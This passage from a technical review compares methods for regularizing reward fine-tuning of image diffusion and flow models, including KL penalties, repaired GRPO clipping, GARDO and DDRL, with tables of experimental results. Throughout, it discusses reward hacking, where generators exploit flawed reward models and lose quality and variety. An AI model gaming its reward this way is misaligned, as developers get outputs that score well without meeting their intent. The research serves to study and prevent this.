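The weight varies with the timestep. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$, which simplifies the formula to about $1.58\,|\Delta t|\,\frac{1-t}{t}\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. For steps of equal size, the penalty for the same difference in velocity is 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$, when the picture is nearly finished, as at $t = 0.9$, when it is mostly noise. The penalty should therefore protect texture and fine detail more strongly than composition.

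*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) argues that regularization should constrain which images the generator makes, whereas a penalty on velocities constrains how it makes them. Such a penalty would apply even if the generator reached the same images by a different path. The paper instead includes the regularization in the reward for each finished image, a method that also works with rewards that have no gradient.

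### Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. They used $\beta = 0.04$ for GenEval and text rendering and $\beta = 0.01$ for PickScore. The task score is the one the generator trained on, and the other columns come from a separate set of varied prompts:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
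|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

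Before training, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text rendering and 21.72 on PickScore.

The most impressive result is on GenEval, where runs with and without the penalty both reached 0.95, but the penalty prevented about 95% of the drop in DeQA's image-quality score. Because the task scores are equal, slower learning can't explain the difference in image quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty has an effect that stopping early would not. The penalty did lengthen training, which they show in learning curves without giving a number for the increase.

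With PickScore, the quality scores hardly show a benefit from the KL penalty, but the penalty prevented the previously described collapse into a single style. The evidence for this is example pictures. Liu and colleagues also report that reward hacking still occasionally occurs for certain prompts, even with the penalty.

He and colleagues measured diversity directly, as the average distance between the vectors of images made for the same prompt. They trained the same generator on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Their run with the penalty also left out the division by $\sigma$, so the fair comparison is with the run that left out only the division:

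| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by $\sigma$ | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), no division by $\sigma$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

The penalty preserved nearly all of the diversity, and the final HPSv3 score was higher than the untrained generator's. But the GenEval score reached only 0.81, so some of the protection may come from less effective training. A run without the penalty would also have done less damage if it had stopped at 0.81.

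The table also includes a direct test of dividing by $\sigma$ in an image generator. Removing the division recovered only about 6% of the lost HPSv3 score, and about 13% when He and colleagues trained on text rendering. Both training rewards come from fixed rules, so the division might matter more with a learned preference model such as HPSv2 or UnifiedReward.

He et al. measured how much a KL penalty slows training with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that trains the velocity directly without calculating the probability of each step. Without a penalty, the model reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps. With $\beta = 0.04$, it reached 0.72 in 400 steps and 0.90 in 1,200. At 1,200 steps, its HPSv3 score was 10.04, compared with 5.66 for the run without a penalty. But its diversity was 13.70, far below the untrained model's 21.84, so the penalty doesn't reliably preserve diversity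 with every training method.

### Repairing the clipping instead

GRPO's clipping is also meant to limit how far the generator moves, but Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, argue that it fails in image generators. Clipping acts on the probability ratio $\rho_t$, whose logarithm is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}}$$

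where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the centres of the two networks' Gaussian distributions and $z$ is the random noise drawn at that step. The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative. The typical ratio is therefore below 1, although for ratios of this kind the exact average is always 1. Steps from good images rarely reach the upper limit of $1+\varepsilon$, so clipping doesn't restrain their reinforcement. In the Flow-GRPO run that the GRPO-Guard researchers examined, no ratio crossed the upper limit, while many crossed the lower one at the last denoising step.

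Their remedy adds the missing amount back and removes the scale that differs between steps:

$$\log\hat{\rho}_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot z$$

The corrected logarithm is centred on zero, so the upper and lower limits apply about equally often. The method also divides each step's contribution by the step's length, because some steps produced updates about 20 times as large as others. The two changes reduced this ratio to about 2.5.

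The main experiments use no KL penalty. For image quality, the researchers averaged HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, with the untrained generator set to 1.00:

| Generator and reward | Task score, before → after the repair | Image quality, before → after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
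| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

Human raters also preferred the repaired version's image quality across 100 comparisons per task. The repaired runs used a lower learning rate, so the clipping may not account for all of the improvement.

*GRPO-Guard* directly compares its repair to Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04 on text rendering. The penalty substantially slowed Flow-GRPO's learning. The repaired version learned faster, and with the penalty it gave better results than Flow-GRPO with the same penalty. The paper reports this in a graph and doesn't say whether the repair alone protects quality better than the penalty alone at equal text accuracy.

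A rough comparison with Liu and colleagues' results suggests that, on GenEval, the repaired clipping doesn't protect as well as the KL penalty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with either method, but its ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the KL penalty and fell from 1.06 to 0.87 with the repaired clipping. The starting scores differ because the test prompts did. UnifiedReward scores moved in the same directions.

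This is expected because clipping only limits each batch's update, while the KL penalty also limits the model's total distance from its starting point. GRPO-Guard acknowledges that its method can't eliminate hacking caused by flaws in the reward model itself.

All three papers share four authors (Jie Liu, Jiajun Liang, Xintao Wang and Pengfei Wan), so their agreement about the penalty's benefits and drawbacks isn't independent confirmation.

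### Does a fixed reference prevent real improvement?

The most common objection to the penalty is that the reference model isn't very good, which is why developers train it further. The formula for the optimum multiplies $p_{\text{ref}}$ by a factor that depends on the reward. If two pictures earn the same reward but the reference model makes one of them a hundred times less often, that picture stays a hundred times less likely after training.

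He and colleagues tested this by training on prompts that asked for one to nine objects, then asking for ten or eleven, which the untrained generator almost never managed:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
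| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly limited the generator's progress after 2,000 steps. The weaker one reduced accuracy on the trained task but barely affected the new counts, so a generator trained with a penalty can still learn to do something the reference model couldn't.

One reply is that developers can choose a smaller $\beta$ and train for longer, since Liu and colleagues reached the same GenEval score with and without the penalty. Another is that some of this restriction is desirable. The penalty discourages all pictures that the reference model almost never makes. These may include correct drawings of ten objects, but they also include the strange images on which reward models are least reliable.

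GARDO tries to do so by penalizing only images whose reward looks suspicious. It compares each image's rank on the training reward with its rank on two scorers not used as rewards, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

$$U(x) = w(x) - \frac{w_1(x)+w_2(x)}{2}$$

Here $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that $x$ beats on the training reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same shares for the other two scorers. An image that beats 95% of the others on text accuracy, but only 20% and 30% on the other scorers, has $U = 0.70$. At first, the method penalizes the 10% of images with the highest $U$. It slowly raises or lowers this percentage when the average $U$ moves outside its recent range.

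The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL term passes a threshold, and at least every 100 steps. A third part of the method multiplies each positive advantage by its image's distance from the nearest neighbour in the group, which favours high-reward images that are unlike the others.

In the GenEval experiment, the selective penalty and the changing reference together reached a GenEval score of 0.95, with an HPSv3 score of 8.61 and a diversity of 19.98. Standard GRPO reached the same GenEval score with an HPSv3 score of 6.73 and a diversity of 15.60. Adding the diversity part raised HPSv3 to 9.27 and diversity to 24.95. This approach keeps most of the speed of training without a penalty and much of the protection a penalty gives, although HPSv3 was still slightly below the untrained generator's 9.70.

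The selective penalty depends on the two extra scorers not sharing the training reward's bias. This assumption is reasonable for text rendering, because neither scorer rewards correct spelling in a blurry picture. It is less certain for HPSv2, because the generator that Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 in their Pref-GRPO experiments also scored higher on both. When He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, they reported better scores on other reward models than with Flow-GRPO, and pictures with fewer unwanted details. But their evaluation includes the two scorers that the method uses to find suspicious images.

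Replacing the reference has a cost that the formula for the optimum makes clear. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, the second reference is $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$, up to a constant, and the next round multiplies it by the same exponential again. After $n$ rounds, the generator's distribution is

$$p_n(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,R(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

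A single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$ would give the same result. Twenty rounds at $\beta = 0.04$ would amount to a penalty of 0.002 against the original model. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in 100 steps, but the errors still accumulate. GARDO lets the model improve more freely, but it doesn't firmly limit total drift. The paper doesn't test the selective penalty and the changing reference separately, so it isn't clear which one preserved the quality.

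### Using real pictures as the anchor

In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to the unreliable penalties given by the usual form of regularization. A plausible reason is that the penalty depends on the reference model's velocity predictions for partly denoised images from the trained generator. Once these images no longer resemble the reference model's training data, those predictions may be unreliable.

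Their method, DDRL, reverses the comparison and measures it on a fixed set of data:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Regularizing with the forward KL divergence amounts to continuing the generator's original training alongside reinforcement learning, using real pictures or pictures from the pretrained model. The usual penalty uses the reverse KL divergence.

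The reverse and forward divergences are sensitive to different failures. Suppose ordinary pictures come in two equally common styles, and the generator produces one of them only once in a million pictures. The reverse divergence is 0.69 and the forward divergence is 6.2. Now suppose half of the generator's pictures are in a garish style that makes up one in a million ordinary pictures. The reverse divergence is then 6.2 and the forward divergence is 0.69. DDRL, which uses the forward divergence, should therefore be better at preserving variety. The usual penalty, which uses the reverse divergence, should react more strongly to a new kind of bad picture, provided the reference model still assigns such pictures low probability.

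A data anchor also answers part of the objection to a weak reference model. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for improving motion in generated video, aims for the distribution

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward. If the data are better than the old generator's output, the anchor itself pulls the generator towards better results. The exponential is the same as before, though, so an overrated feature that is common in the data still becomes more common.

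*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses DDRL as a baseline on the generator Z-Image. After training on GenEval, the DDRL model scored 0.923 on GenEval and 3.64 on DeQA. Before this training, Z-Image scored 0.258 and 3.02 without classifier-free guidance. This sampling technique strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing predictions made with and without the prompt. Developers normally use it, so the scores without it are easy to beat.

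The paper argues that limiting how far the generator moves isn't enough, because the direction of the movement also matters. A penalty on distance alone would be the same for a change that improves the match to the prompt and an equally large change that only makes the colours stronger. The paper's own regularizer encourages changes that resemble the effect of guidance in the pretrained model.

### What do current systems use?

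Practice in 2026 is divided on whether to regularize the image generator. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, most reward training of flow-matching models uses the velocity penalty. The policy-gradient algorithm in *FAIL* also includes a KL penalty. *Think Before You Score* sets $\beta = 0$ for its image generators but keeps a KL penalty when training the reward model.

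Leaving out the KL penalty makes sense if the reward model is reliable enough or the training short enough, and it avoids having to run a reference model. But *Think Before You Score* didn't measure diversity, so its results don't show whether its generators lost variety without the penalty.
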